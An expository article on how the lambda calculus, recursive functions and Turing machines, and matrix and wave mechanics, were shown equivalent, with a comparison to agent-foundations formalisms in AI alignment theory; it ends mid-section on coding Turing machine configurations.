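# Rival formalisms later proved equivalent: models of computation, early quantum mechanics, and the comparison with AI alignment theory

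## When two formal theories count as equivalent

A formalism is a precise mathematical language with rules, which people use to define or calculate something. Sometimes people build different formalisms for the same purpose, and someone later proves that they agree. In one of the best-known cases, physicists combined two rival quantum theories, matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, into a single theory between 1926 and 1932. In another, logicians proved in 1936 and 1937 that three very different definitions of calculation (the lambda calculus, the general recursive functions and Turing machines) pick out exactly the same functions. Researchers in AI alignment theory now have several formalisms of their own, and at least one of them has named the case from logic as the kind of success he hopes for. How far the comparison goes depends on what "agree" means, and the logicians and the physicists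 meant different things by it.

### The two historical problems

The logicians' problem came from David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann. In 1928 they asked for a procedure that would take any statement of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", and answer yes or no according to whether the statement holds in every possible structure. Anyone who found such a procedure could simply have written it down, and readers would have recognised it without needing a definition of the word "procedure". A proof that none exists is harder, because it has to rule out every method anyone might ever devise, and for that a mathematician must first say exactly what a method is. Alonzo Church built a definition on the lambda calculus, in which one calculates by rewriting expressions. Kurt Gödel, following a suggestion of Jacques Herbrand, used finite systems of equations. Alan Turing described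 a machine with a finite table of instructions and an unbounded tape. Church and Turing each proved in 1936 that the procedure Hilbert and Ackermann wanted does not exist. (That these definitions capture everything a mechanical procedure can calculate is the Church-Turing thesis, a separate claim from their agreement with one another.)

Physicists wanted a theory of spectral lines, the sharply separated frequencies at which atoms emit light. By the early 1920s quantum theory had many successes but no general method for calculating the lines' frequencies and intensities. John von Neumann later recalled a collection of "heterogeneous and partially contradictory fragments" (quoted in Zalamea 2016, *Chasing Individuation*). In July 1925 Werner Heisenberg gave up on electron orbits, which nobody could observe, and built a theory directly on the frequencies and amplitudes of the emitted light.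 Max Born saw that Heisenberg's odd rule for multiplying physical quantities was the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices, which led to matrix mechanics. Between January and June 1926, Erwin Schrödinger submitted four papers that described the atom by a wave obeying a differential equation. The two theories gave the same energies for hydrogen. Their agreement on the harmonic oscillator (a mass on a spring) was more striking, because there both departed from the older quantum theory. Schrödinger called the agreement "very strange".

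*Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall 2018) distinguishes the relation between matrix and wave mechanics from wave-particle duality, with which readers sometimes confuse it. In Weatherall's account, matrix and wave mechanics were both full theories that one could try to prove equivalent, whereas duality concerned two pictures of matter, neither with a well-defined theory behind it.

### AI alignment and agent foundations

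AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of it involves experiments on existing systems. Researchers in agent foundations, a theoretical branch, look for mathematical definitions of agency, belief and goals because they think nobody can reason reliably about powerful AI agents without knowing what an agent is. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Alex Altair compares the hoped-for result to Newton's *Principia* and to the Church-Turing thesis, which gave people a way to work out what computers can and cannot do.

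No such result exists yet, and this is the main reason for the variety of languages. Altair (2025) writes in *Agent foundations* that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. He lists probability theory for belief, computability theory for the limits on what any agent could work out, and dynamical systems (the study of states that change over time) for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. A definition can handle one of these topics well and another badly. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined by combining probability with computability. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI fails in specific ways as a model of an agent embedded in its environment.

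Two of these languages can share a good deal of mathematics without coinciding. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets side by side a picture of the agent from economics and one from neuroscience. In both, the world has hidden states z, the agent receives observations x, and it acts by a policy π, a rule for choosing actions from what it has seen so far. The economist's agent has a utility function u, which gives a number to every possible history of the world, and it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The neuroscientist's agent has a goal distribution g, a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. It picks a policy that makes the following quantity small:

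F(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The first sum is the agent's expected surprise, measured against its goal. If an animal's g puts nearly all its probability on normal body temperature, being chilled counts as a surprise, and the animal acts to get warm. The second sum is how much information the agent expects its observations to carry about the hidden state.

If we define a utility function by u = Σₜ log g(xₜ), the first sum becomes expected utility with a minus sign, so an agent that minimised that sum alone would maximise expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility on single observations is the logarithm of some g, up to an additive constant. But the translation is only partial. The information sum has no counterpart in the economist's theory, where an agent values information only as a means to something else, and a utility function that depends on hidden states or on the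 order of events need not correspond to any g.

Some people doubt that agency will ever be formalised as neatly as computation was. An anonymous commenter on Altair's post argued that computation may be nearly unique in this respect, and that most intuitive concepts have been hard to formalise. A successful translation between two definitions of agency would be some evidence against this view, though how much depends on what the translation preserves.

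### Four senses of equivalence

Two formalisms are *extensionally equivalent* if they define exactly the same set of functions, even if they use different steps. For example, polynomials with whole-number coefficients can be written in two notations. The first allows only expanded forms, which are sums of terms, such as x² + x. The second allows any expression that combines variables and whole numbers with plus and times, such as x(x + 1). Multiplying out the brackets turns every expression in the second notation into an expanded one, and every expanded polynomial is already an expression in the second notation, so the two define the same functions. Proofs of extensional equivalence usually work this way, by giving a translation in each direction.

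The proof does not show how long the translated expression will be. For example, the product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + xₙ) has n brackets, but multiplying it out gives 2ⁿ terms, which is more than a billion when n is 30.

Computer scientists often want *simulation with bounded overhead*, where each formalism can imitate the other's steps without an explosion of this kind. The usual standard is the invariance thesis of Slot and van Emde Boas. Accattoli and Dal Lago (2016), in *(Leftmost-Outermost) Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed*, state it as the claim that reasonable models of computation simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory. For instance, a one-tape Turing machine can imitate a two-tape machine by storing the contents of both tapes side by side and sweeping across them to carry out each step. If the two-tape machine runs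 for T steps, it reaches at most about T cells on each tape, so one sweep takes on the order of T moves and the whole imitation takes on the order of T².

If two formalisms can simulate each other with bounded overhead, they define the same functions, but the polynomials show that the reverse fails. The lambda calculus is a subtler case because a single rewriting step can copy a large expression into many places, which makes it hard to decide how much work counts as one step. Dal Lago and Martini (2005), in *An Invariant Cost Model for the Lambda Calculus*, remark that the calculus has no clear notion of a constant-time step. One proposal counts "optimal parallel" steps, each of which combines many rewritings. Under that count, some expressions finish in a polynomial number of steps although the underlying work grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Accattoli and Dal Lago proved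 that counting ordinary steps is reasonable for time if the leftmost-outermost step is always taken first. *The Weak Call-By-Value λ-Calculus is Reasonable for Both Time and Space* (2019) adds a linear bound on memory for a restricted version of the calculus, more than eighty years after logicians had settled which functions the calculus defines.

An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one correspondence h between two structures that preserves all their operations and relations. *Morita Equivalence* (Barrett and Halvorson, 2015) gives the condition for an operation f as h(f(a, b)) = f(h(a), h(b)). This means that combining two elements and then translating the result is the same as translating them and then combining. For example, h(a) = 10ᵃ is an isomorphism from the real numbers with addition to the positive real numbers with multiplication, since 10ᵃ⁺ᵇ = 10ᵃ × 10ᵇ.

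Multiplying out brackets is not an isomorphism between the two ways of writing polynomials, because it sends both x(x + 1) and x² + x to x² + x, even though the two ways express the same functions. An isomorphism can also be impractical to use. Tally marks and decimal numerals are isomorphic under addition and multiplication, but writing a trillion takes thirteen decimal digits or a trillion tally marks. Isomorphic theories can also have different subjects. Weatherall borrows an example from Bas van Fraassen, in which the same mathematics describes a pollen grain drifting in a fluid and the movement of stock prices. One can replace "position" with "price" throughout, but nobody would conclude that finance is a branch of fluid physics.

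Two theories are *empirically equivalent* if they make the same predictions wherever either applies. The usual example is Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics. Bohmian mechanics gives every particle an exact position at all times, which the standard theory does not. The argument that their predictions match treats every measurement, even of spin or energy, as a measurement of position, and it depends on assumptions about what kinds of apparatus are possible. Few philosophers regard the two as one theory, since they differ on the laws of nature and even on whether the world is deterministic.

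Empirical equivalence is also hard to establish, because it requires a way of describing observations that favours neither theory. For example, it is unclear what Newtonian gravitation predicts near a black hole. Agreement on some problems also doesn't establish agreement on all of them, and in early 1926 physicists had only a handful of solved problems on which matrix and wave mechanics agreed. The question of empirical equivalence does not arise for purely mathematical formalisms such as the lambda calculus, which by themselves predict nothing about the world.

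### How philosophers of science grade equivalence

Philosophers of science have mostly asked when two theories of physics are the same theory. Clark Glymour proposed in 1970 that they should be *definitionally equivalent*, meaning that adding definitions of the other's vocabulary to each theory produces two theories with exactly the same consequences. A theory of ordering that uses < and one that uses ≤ meet this condition, because x ≤ y can abbreviate "x < y or x = y", and x < y can abbreviate "x ≤ y and x ≠ y". Physicists seldom write their theories in first-order logic, so in practice Glymour used a looser condition, that each model of one theory (each situation it allows) should convert into a unique model of the other. *Dualities in Physics* (2025) points out that he considered his criterion necessary for equivalence but not sufficient.

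Newtonian gravitation has two versions that give the same trajectories. In the usual version, a gravitational field accelerates bodies. In the "geometrised" version, there is no such field, and bodies follow the straightest available paths through a curved spacetime. Glymour judged the two inequivalent because several different fields correspond to one curved spacetime, so the conversion back to a field is not unique. Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, objected that requiring a unique conversion misses an important kind of equivalence. The same requirement would make the potential and field formulations of electromagnetism different theories, yet physicists switch between them freely because they regard many potentials as descriptions of the same situation. He proposed *categorical equivalence*, which requires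 the conversion to be unique only up to differences that physicists already treat as no difference. Under this criterion, whether the two versions of Newtonian gravitation are equivalent depends on whether one regards the various fields as descriptions of the same situation, and the mathematics alone cannot decide that.

Barrett and Halvorson proved that definitional equivalence implies categorical equivalence and that the converse fails. They think the first is too strict and the second too liberal. Empirical equivalence is the weakest criterion, because philosophers require it in addition to any formal criterion, to exclude cases like the pollen grain and the stock market. In *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?*, Weatherall and Meskhidze (2024) apply this ranking to teleparallel gravity, which explains gravity by the torsion, or twisting, of a flat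 spacetime. It makes the same predictions as general relativity locally, and physicists commonly call the two equivalent, but they fail even the categorical test because each model of general relativity corresponds to many models of teleparallel gravity. Treating those models as identical turns the theory back into general relativity.

Other philosophers, including Lawrence Sklar and Kevin Coffey, reject formal criteria altogether and hold that equivalence depends on what physicists take the theories to mean. Those who want a formal criterion still have work to do. In *Found in Translation*, Meadows (2025) is still trying to define interdefinability for two theories when neither has a natural formulation in first-order logic.

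The computability proofs of 1936 and 1937 established extensional equivalence and were not expected to bound the computing resources required. In quantum mechanics, the two theories were first shown to make the same predictions for a few systems. The later question was whether they were isomorphic, and the difficulty was finding the right structures to compare. In *What Scientific Theories Could Not Be*, Halvorson (2012) observes that an algebra of matrices is not isomorphic to a space of wave functions, but he still considers the two theories equivalent. Von Neumann eventually compared their spaces of states instead, each of which is a Hilbert space, a possibly infinite-dimensional vector space with lengths and angles. In alignment theory, no single sense of equivalence fits all the results. Levine's formula translates between parts of two formalisms. John Wentworth and David Lorell, whose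 work Levine also describes, start from two models that make the same predictions and ask when their internal variables must translate into one another.

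## Lambda calculus and recursive functions, 1932 to 1936

Church's original aim was to find a foundation for mathematics, not to define calculation. In two papers of 1932 and 1933 he proposed a new logic that he hoped would serve this purpose and avoid the paradoxes of set theory without Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of types. Besides symbols for "not", "and" and "there exists", the logic had a notation for functions. Mathematicians usually write x² + x both for a number that depends on x and for the rule that takes each x to x² + x. Church wrote λx.(x² + x) for the rule, so (λx.(x² + x))(3) is 12.

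Stephen Kleene, then a graduate student at Princeton, took Church's course on this logic in the autumn of 1931. That term von Neumann gave a talk on Gödel's new incompleteness theorems. The second theorem is that a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency. Church thought his logic might be different enough to escape the theorems. In 1932 Gödel asked him whether one could prove his logic consistent relative to *Principia Mathematica*, the system of Whitehead and Russell. Church replied that the only evidence for the consistency of *Principia* was that people had used it for some time without finding a contradiction, and that an equal amount of work on his own system should provide equal evidence (quoted in Zach, *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*).

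Kleene and another student, J. Barkley Rosser, did some of that work, and by the spring of 1934 they had derived a contradiction. Kleene (1981) remarks in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that Church had been right about Gödel's theorem, since Church's logic proved everything, including its own consistency. The derivation used Gödel's method of numbering formulas to reproduce Richard's paradox inside the logic. Suppose a logic can list all the functions of positive integers that it defines, as f₁, f₂, f₃, … Then it can also define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. But g must be on the list, say as fₖ, so g(k) equals both fₖ(k) and fₖ(k) + 1.

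Kleene had already written a thesis that developed arithmetic inside this logic. All its formal definitions used only the notation for functions, so he could keep them when he rewrote the thesis in 1934. He kept only as much of the rest as the proof of inconsistency needed. The part of the logic that deals only with functions is the lambda calculus.

### Terms, reduction and numerals

The calculus has three kinds of expressions, called terms. A variable such as x is a term. If M and N are terms, so is MN, which means the function M applied to the argument N. If M is a term, so is λx.M, the function that takes x to M. Every function takes one argument but may return another function, so λx.λy.M serves as a function of two arguments. The usual abbreviations are λxy.M for λx.λy.M, and MNP for (MN)P.

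One calculates by *reduction*. Wherever a term contains (λx.M)N, one may replace that part by M with N substituted for x. For example, (λx.xx)y reduces to yy. Sometimes one has to rename a variable first. The term λxy.x takes x and returns a function whose value is always x, so (λxy.x)y should be the function whose value is always y. Substituting without renaming gives λy.y, the identity function. Renaming the inner y to z first gives the right answer, λz.y. When a term has no part of the form (λx.M)N left, it is in *normal form* and the calculation is over. Some calculations never end, such as that of (λx.xx)(λx.xx), which reduces to itself.

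A term can often be reduced in several places, and Church and Rosser proved that the choice cannot lead to different answers. If M reduces to both A and B, there is some term C to which A and B both reduce. If A and B are in normal form, neither can be reduced further, so they must be the same term apart from the names of bound variables. Kleene recalls that before this proof he and his colleagues had relied on the intended meaning of the terms, which gave little assurance once the logic that supplied the meaning had turned out to be inconsistent.

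Church represented the number n by the operation of applying a function n times:

1 = λfx.f x

2 = λfx.f(f x)

3 = λfx.f(f(f x))

To add m and n, one applies f n times and then m more times, which gives the term plus = λmnfx.m f (n f x). The calculation of 2 + 1 takes six reductions:

1. Substituting 2 for m and 1 for n turns plus 2 1 into λfx.2 f (1 f x).
2. The part 1 f x is short for (λfx.f x) f x, and two reductions turn it into f x. The whole term is now λfx.2 f (f x).
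3. The part 2 f (f x) is short for (λfx.f(f x)) f (f x), and two more reductions turn it into f(f(f x)). The result is λfx.f(f(f x)), which is 3.

Reducing the part with the 2 first would also have given the same result, by way of λfx.f(f(1 f x)). Rosser found this definition of addition and λmnf.m(n f) for multiplication. For powers he needed only λmn.n m, since applying the numeral n to the numeral m gives mⁿ.

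A function f is *lambda-definable* if there is a term F such that, for every number n, F applied to the numeral for n reduces to the numeral for f(n). Not every term stands for a number or a function of numbers. Let succ be λnfx.f(n f x), which adds one, and let W be λw.succ(ww). Then WW reduces to succ(WW). If WW stood for a number, that number would equal its own successor, which would contradict the axioms of arithmetic. But WW has no normal form, so it never reduces to a numeral.

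### The predecessor function

In his thesis, Kleene wanted to prove Peano's axioms for arithmetic. To prove the axiom that two numbers with the same successor are equal, he planned to define a predecessor function, which takes each number to the one before. But Church's numerals only repeat an operation a given number of times, and it was not obvious how to repeat it one time fewer. Kleene first found different numerals that made the problem easy. Church rejected them because he had chosen his own to make definition by induction convenient.

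The solution came to Kleene in a dentist's office in late January or early February 1932. Start with the triple (1, 1, 1), and repeatedly replace (a, b, c) by (b, c, c + 1):

(1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5), …

After n replacements, the first entry is the predecessor of n. (Church's numbers began at 1, and Kleene let 1 be its own predecessor.) The numeral n can carry out these replacements because it repeats an operation n times. When Kleene showed this to Church, Church said he had just about convinced himself that no term for the predecessor existed.

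Modern versions of the predecessor function use pairs. They start with (0, 0) and repeatedly replace (a, b) with (a + 1, a), which gives (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and so on, where the second number is the predecessor of the first. The pair of M and N can be written as the term λz.zMN, which gives M when applied to λab.a and N when applied to λab.b.

Kleene could not do it this way because Church allowed λx.M only if x occurs in M. This rule excludes the numeral 0, λfx.x, and also λab.a. Without 0, the count starts from 1 and reaches n + 1 after n steps. That is two more than the predecessor, so Kleene had to remember three successive values. The rule also makes it awkward to discard unwanted entries. In *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* (1941), Church discards an unwanted numeral by applying it to the identity function. Repeating the identity any number of times gives the identity, so the numeral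 disappears.

Later authors dropped the rule. This changes some properties of the calculus, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lambda Calculi* states that it changes none. Under Church's rule, if a term has a normal form, then so does every part of it, and every order of reduction eventually finishes. Without the rule, (λx.y)((λx.xx)(λx.xx)) reduces to y if one starts on the left, but runs forever if one keeps reducing the argument. The Church-Rosser theorem holds either way. The constructions below use the modern calculus, with zero, because it makes them shorter.

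### General recursive functions

Recursive definitions were much older than the lambda calculus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, Hermann Grassmann and Charles Sanders Peirce first gave the familiar one for addition, in 1861 and 1881. If S(x) is the number after x, it consists of two equations:

add(x, 0) = x

add(x, S(y)) = S(add(x, y))

*Primitive recursion* defines a function by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting each later value from the one before. The primitive recursive functions are those built by composition and primitive recursion from zero, the successor function and the projections, each of which returns one of its arguments. They include nearly all the functions of ordinary number theory, such as the nth prime and the greatest common divisor.

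But they do not include every function that people can calculate. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a counterexample, of which this is a simplified version:

A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)

A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Anyone with enough patience can compute any value from these equations, but the function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. A(3, 2) is 29, while A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

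In lectures at Princeton between February and May 1934, Gödel gave a definition meant to cover every kind of recursion. By then he had rejected Church's proposal to identify the calculable functions with the lambda-definable ones. Herbrand had suggested in a 1931 letter that a function be called recursive if it was the only solution of some set of equations. But such equations do not always provide a way to calculate the solution, so Gödel required that the function's values follow from the equations by fixed rules.

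Church and Kleene's form of the definition uses two rules to derive equations. The first substitutes a numeral for a variable throughout an equation, and the second replaces an expression with another shown equal to it by a derived equation. A function φ is *general recursive* if there is a finite set of equations from which one can derive, for every choice of arguments, exactly one equation of the form φ(x) = m, where x and m are numerals. The equation φ(x) = φ(x) fails this test because it yields no values, and the pair φ(0) = 0 and φ(0) = S(0) fails because it yields two values for φ(0).

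For 2 + 1, the numerals are S(S(0)) for 2 and S(0) for 1, and the derivation is short:

1. Substitute 2 for x and 0 for y in the second equation for addition: add(2, S(0)) = S(add(2, 0)).
2. Substitute 2 for x in the first equation: add(2, 0) = 2.
3. Replace add(2, 0) by 2 in the equation from step 1: add(2, S(0)) = S(2), which is 3.

Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, points out that one can calculate any value of a general recursive function by listing everything derivable from its equations until that value appears. He anticipates the objection that this is not a method unless there is a constructive proof that the value will appear. He replies that anyone who objects should read "there exists" in the definition constructively, and he leaves the criterion for constructiveness to the reader.

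### Kleene's normal form theorem

Kleene found a much more uniform description of these functions by turning derivations into numbers. The technique, *arithmetisation*, comes from Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness. Each symbol is assigned a number, and an expression whose symbols have the numbers t₁, t₂, t₃, … is assigned 2 to the power t₁, times 3 to the power t₂, times 5 to the power t₃, and so on through the primes. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so factorising the expression's number recovers its symbols.

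Church applied the same technique to lambda terms. He gave λ the number 1, opening brackets 11, closing brackets 13, and the variables a, b, c, … the primes from 17 upwards. He wrote the identity function as λa[a], so its number is 2¹ × 3¹⁷ × 5¹¹ × 7¹⁷ × 11¹³, which has 45 digits. This numbering turns questions about expressions into questions about numbers, which recursive functions can answer. A derivation is a list of expressions, so it can have a number as well.

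The theorem says that for every general recursive function φ there is a number e such that

φ(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y))

where μy means "the least y such that". The number e encodes the equations that define φ. T(e, x, y) holds if y encodes a derivation from those equations that ends with φ(x) = m for some numeral m, and U reads m off from y. For addition, e would encode the two equations above, one possible y would encode the derivation for 2 + 1, and U would return 3. The same U and T work for every function of a given number of arguments. Only e changes.

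Both U and T are primitive recursive. To check a derivation, one checks that each line is one of the original equations or follows by a rule from earlier lines. The amount of checking is known in advance because the derivation is given, but someone searching for a derivation may not know how far to look. If some primitive recursive function gave a limit on y for each x, the whole calculation would be primitive recursive, because one could try every y up to the limit. No primitive recursive function can give such a limit for Ackermann's function. The theorem therefore shows that the general recursive functions add only a single unlimited search to the primitive recursive ones.

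Kleene explains that he came to the theorem through the lambda calculus. He wanted to prove that every general recursive function is lambda-definable, and he already knew how to write primitive recursions and searches as lambda terms. The result would follow at once if he could build every general recursive function from these. His 1936 proof listed the equations derivable from a given system. He thought the 1943 version, which uses a test T for whole derivations, was the best.

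### From recursive functions to lambda terms

Because of the normal form theorem, we need to translate only the primitive recursive functions and one search into lambda terms. Among the basic functions, zero is λfx.x, the successor function is succ, and the projection that picks the second of three arguments is λabc.b. If the terms G and H define g and h, then λx.G(Hx) defines their composition g(h(x)), and functions of several arguments work the same way.

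The predecessor trick also works for primitive recursion. Suppose that φ(0) = a and φ(n + 1) = g(n, φ(n)). Start with the pair (0, a) and repeatedly replace (k, v) by (k + 1, g(k, v)). After n replacements the pair is (n, φ(n)). For the factorial function the pairs are (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 6), so 3! is 6. Any further arguments of φ stay fixed. Church credits this method to Paul Bernays, who described it in a letter of May 1935. Bernays could use pairs because he allowed functions that ignore their argument, while Church's version uses triples. Kleene had earlier translated primitive recursion differently, using definitions by cases.

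An unlimited search has to be able to make a choice and to start itself again. For the choice, let true be λab.a and false be λab.b, so that true M N reduces to M and false M N reduces to N. The term iszero = λn.n(λz.false) true then gives true for 0 and false for every other numeral. To restart, the search uses the same kind of self-application as the "number" that equals its own successor. Let

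W = λwgy.iszero (g y) y (w w g (succ y))

and let search be WW. Then search g y reduces to

iszero (g y) y (search g (succ y))

If g(y) is 0, the search returns y; otherwise it tries y + 1. For example, to find the smallest y whose square is at least 5, let g(y) be 5 − y², or 0 if that is negative. (This subtraction applies the predecessor function repeatedly.) From y = 0 onward, the values of g are 5, 4, 1 and 0, so the search returns 3. If g never reaches 0, the search never stops. Kleene called his original version the "perpetual motion function".

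Now let φ be any general recursive function, with its number e. Let T be a term that gives 0 when the test succeeds and 1 when it fails, and let U be a term for the function that reads off the answer. Then

λx.U(search (λy.T e x y) 0)

defines φ. The search always ends, because the definition of a general recursive function guarantees that there is a derivation to find.

### From lambda terms to recursive functions

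For the other direction, suppose that the term F defines a function f. One can calculate f(n) by reducing F n until a numeral appears, so the task is to describe this process with recursive functions. After numbering the terms, one proceeds as follows:

1. From n, calculate the number of the numeral for n, and from that the number of the term F n.
2. Search for the least y that encodes a list of terms that starts with F n, ends with a numeral, and in which each term reduces to the next in one step.
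3. Read off the numeral at the end of the list.

The proof mainly requires that a recursive function can recognise a single reduction. To decide whether M reduces to N in one step, one takes each part of M that has the form (λx.P)Q, carries out the substitution and compares the result with N. M has finitely many parts, and the lengths of M and N limit the work in advance, so the test is primitive recursive. Church states only that the relation is recursive, which is enough for the proof. Checking a whole list repeats this test a known number of times. The only unbounded search is therefore the one in step 2, and it succeeds because F defines f.

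There are usually many such lists, since one can reduce F n in different orders. The Church-Rosser theorem guarantees that they all end with the same numeral. Without it, F n might reduce to both 5 and 7, and the search would return whichever came from the list with the smaller number. Church himself enumerated the terms reachable from F n by reductions and reversed reductions, and took the first in normal form. He followed a suggestion of Kleene's and fixed the alphabetical order in which the bound variables must appear, so that each numeral had only one spelling.

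The equivalence is only extensional. Applied to the term plus, the method above gives a search through encoded lists of lambda terms. This search computes the same sums as the two equations for addition, but by a different procedure.

Church used the translation into lambda terms to prove that no recursive function can decide whether a term has a normal form. If one could, he could list the terms that have a normal form as A₁, A₂, A₃, … and define a function E as follows. If Aₙ n reduces to a numeral m, let E(n) be m + 1; otherwise, let it be 1. E would be recursive, so some term would define it. That term would have a normal form (here Church relied on his rule about variables), so it would be on the list, say as Aₖ. Then Aₖ k would reduce to the numeral for E(k), but E(k) is defined as one more than the number Aₖ k reduces to. The argument is very close to the paradox that had ruined his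 logic, but here the contradiction refutes only the assumption that a recursive function can decide the question.

### Who proved the equivalence

Modern accounts disagree about who proved the equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* says that Church proved it in his 1936 paper, while Zach credits Kleene. Church wrote that the proof was "due chiefly to Kleene", and partly to himself and Rosser.

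According to Church's footnotes, Kleene was the first to prove that every recursive function is lambda-definable in Church's version of the calculus. Rosser had already proved this for the version in which a function may ignore its argument. Church and Kleene independently proved the converse at about the same time. The converse depends on the Church-Rosser theorem, which Church and Rosser proved together. Church only briefly indicated the proofs of many supporting theorems about the numbering of terms, and referred readers to a forthcoming paper by Kleene. Kleene recalls that he and Church both published proofs in 1936.

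Logicians still did not like the two formalisms equally after the proof. Kleene had received "rather chilly receptions" when he lectured on lambda-definability between 1933 and 1935, and he switched to working with recursive functions, which he thought were closer to traditional mathematics. In 1981 he regretted not having continued to work on the lambda calculus as well.

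## Turing machines and the lambda calculus, 1936 to 1937

Turing worked out his definition of calculation without knowing of Church's. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), Turing compared a person working out the digits of a number to a machine with finitely many states. The machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and it scans one square at a time. For each state and scanned symbol, a finite table specifies what to print, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Church called these devices "Turing machines" in his 1937 review of the paper.

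### A machine that adds 1

In unary notation, a row of n 1s stands for the number n. The following machine adds 1 to such a number. It starts in state a on the leftmost 1.

| State | Scanned square | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | right | a |
| a | blank | 1 | left | b |
| b | 1 | 1 | left | b |
| b | blank | nothing | right | stop |

A *configuration* consists of everything on the tape, the machine's state and its position. One can write it on a single line by putting the state just before the scanned square. With □ for a blank and s for the stop state, the calculation for the input 2 is:

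1. a11
2. 1a1
3. 11a□
4. 1b11
5. b111
6. b□111
7. s111

In state a the machine moves to the end of the row and prints another 1. In state b it goes back to the beginning. The sum is already on the tape by line 4, but returning to the beginning lets another machine start from there, so running this one twice adds 2. One run on an input n takes 2n + 2 steps.

Turing's own machines started with a blank tape and were meant to keep printing 0s and 1s forever. If a machine printed only finitely many, he called it "circular" and counted it as a failure. He used an endless sequence to define a function whose value at n is the number of 1s between the nth 0 and the next one. One of his first examples, a machine with five states, prints 001011011101111… By this definition, the machine computes n − 1, which is essentially the predecessor function that had given Kleene so much trouble.

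### The appendix of August 1936

Turing learned of Church's work before his paper was printed, and on 28 August 1936 he added an appendix outlining a proof that their definitions agree. It deals with sequences of 0s and 1s. A term M defines such a sequence if M n converts to the numeral 2 when the nth figure is 1, and to the numeral 1 when the nth figure is 0. (Church had no numeral for 0.)

To print the nth figure, Turing's machine writes down M n and generates all the terms that M n can be converted into by reductions or reversed reductions. It compares each term with the numerals 1 and 2. One of these numerals must eventually appear, and by the Church-Rosser theorem they cannot both appear.

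There are usually several ways to convert a term, so Turing first described a machine that waits for an outside operator to make each choice. He then removed the operator with a method he had used earlier in the paper for listing proofs. If every choice is between 0 and 1, putting a 1 in front of a series of choices turns it into a binary number. For example, the choices 0, 1, 1 become 1011, which is eleven. The machine tries every series of choices by counting through the numbers.

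He did not write out the table for a single reduction, but the work is clerical. To reduce (λx.xx)y, a machine could proceed like this:

1. Find a function that has an argument, and match the brackets to see where the body xx and the argument y end.
2. Copy the body onto a blank part of the tape, one symbol at a time, marking each symbol to keep its place.
3. Whenever the next symbol is the variable x, copy the whole argument instead. This gives yy.

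In a longer term, the machine would also copy whatever surrounds the reduced part and rename variables where necessary. It needs the tape even to match brackets, because its finitely many states cannot count brackets nested to any depth. Turing already had general-purpose tables for finding, copying, comparing and erasing marked symbols. He also renamed Church's variables from a, b, c, … to x, x′, x″, … so that a finite alphabet would be enough.

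The other half of the appendix turns a machine into a lambda term. Turing wrote each configuration as a number. He replaced the kth state with D followed by k As, and each symbol with D followed by some number of Cs (two for the symbol 1), then replaced A, C and D with the digits 1, 2 and 3. The configuration a11, where a is the first state, becomes DADCCDCC and then 31322322. Suppose a term F takes the number of each configuration to the number of the next, and r is the numeral for the starting configuration. A Church numeral n repeats an operation n times, so n F r reduces to the numeral for the configuration after n steps.

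Most steps print no figure, so two more terms are needed. One detects whether a step printed 0, 1 or neither, and the other finds the step that printed the nth figure. Turing omitted the proof that A exists, and for several other terms he referred readers to the methods of Kleene's thesis. In his review, Church accurately described the appendix as a sketch.

### The circle of 1937

By the following year Turing was at Princeton, where Church taught. Turing (1937), in *Computability and λ-definability*, gave a fuller proof, this time for functions of positive integers. It has three parts:

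1. Every lambda-definable function is Turing-computable.
2. Every Turing-computable function is general recursive.
3. Every general recursive function is lambda-definable.

Three proofs, each leading from one definition to the next in a circle, establish all six implications between the three definitions. Kleene had already published the third, which translates recursive functions into lambda terms. Turing therefore no longer had to build lambda terms for his machines, the step where the appendix had left out the most. He only had to show that the functions they computed were recursive and then apply Kleene's translation.

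#### From machines to recursive functions

To prove the second part, one codes configurations as numbers and shows that a single step is a recursive function. *Three computational models and its equivalence* (García López, 2020) uses powers of primes for the coding, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow than Turing's strings of digits. A simplified version works for the machine that adds 1.

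Number the squares of the tape 0, 1, 2, … and let the input begin on square 1. Three numbers describe a configuration:

- w is the sum of 2ⁱ over all squares i that contain a 1. For the input 2 it is 2¹ + 2² = 6.
- q is the state: 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for stop.
- p is the number of the scanned square.

The number of the whole configuration is 2^w × 3^q × 5^p, and factorising it recovers w, q and p. The starting configuration has the number 2⁶ × 3⁰ × 5¹ = 320.

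To find out what the machine is scanning, divide w by 2ᵖ and drop any remainder. The scanned square contains a 1 if the result is odd and is blank if it is even. Each line of the table then becomes a small piece of arithmetic. In state a on a 1, for instance, p goes up by one. In state a on a blank, w goes up by 2ᵖ, q becomes 1 and p goes down by one. The stop state changes nothing. The function *next*, which takes the number of each configuration to the number of the one after it, is therefore primitive recursive, and so is the function that gives the configuration after t steps:

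conf(0) = 320

conf(t + 1) = next(conf(t))

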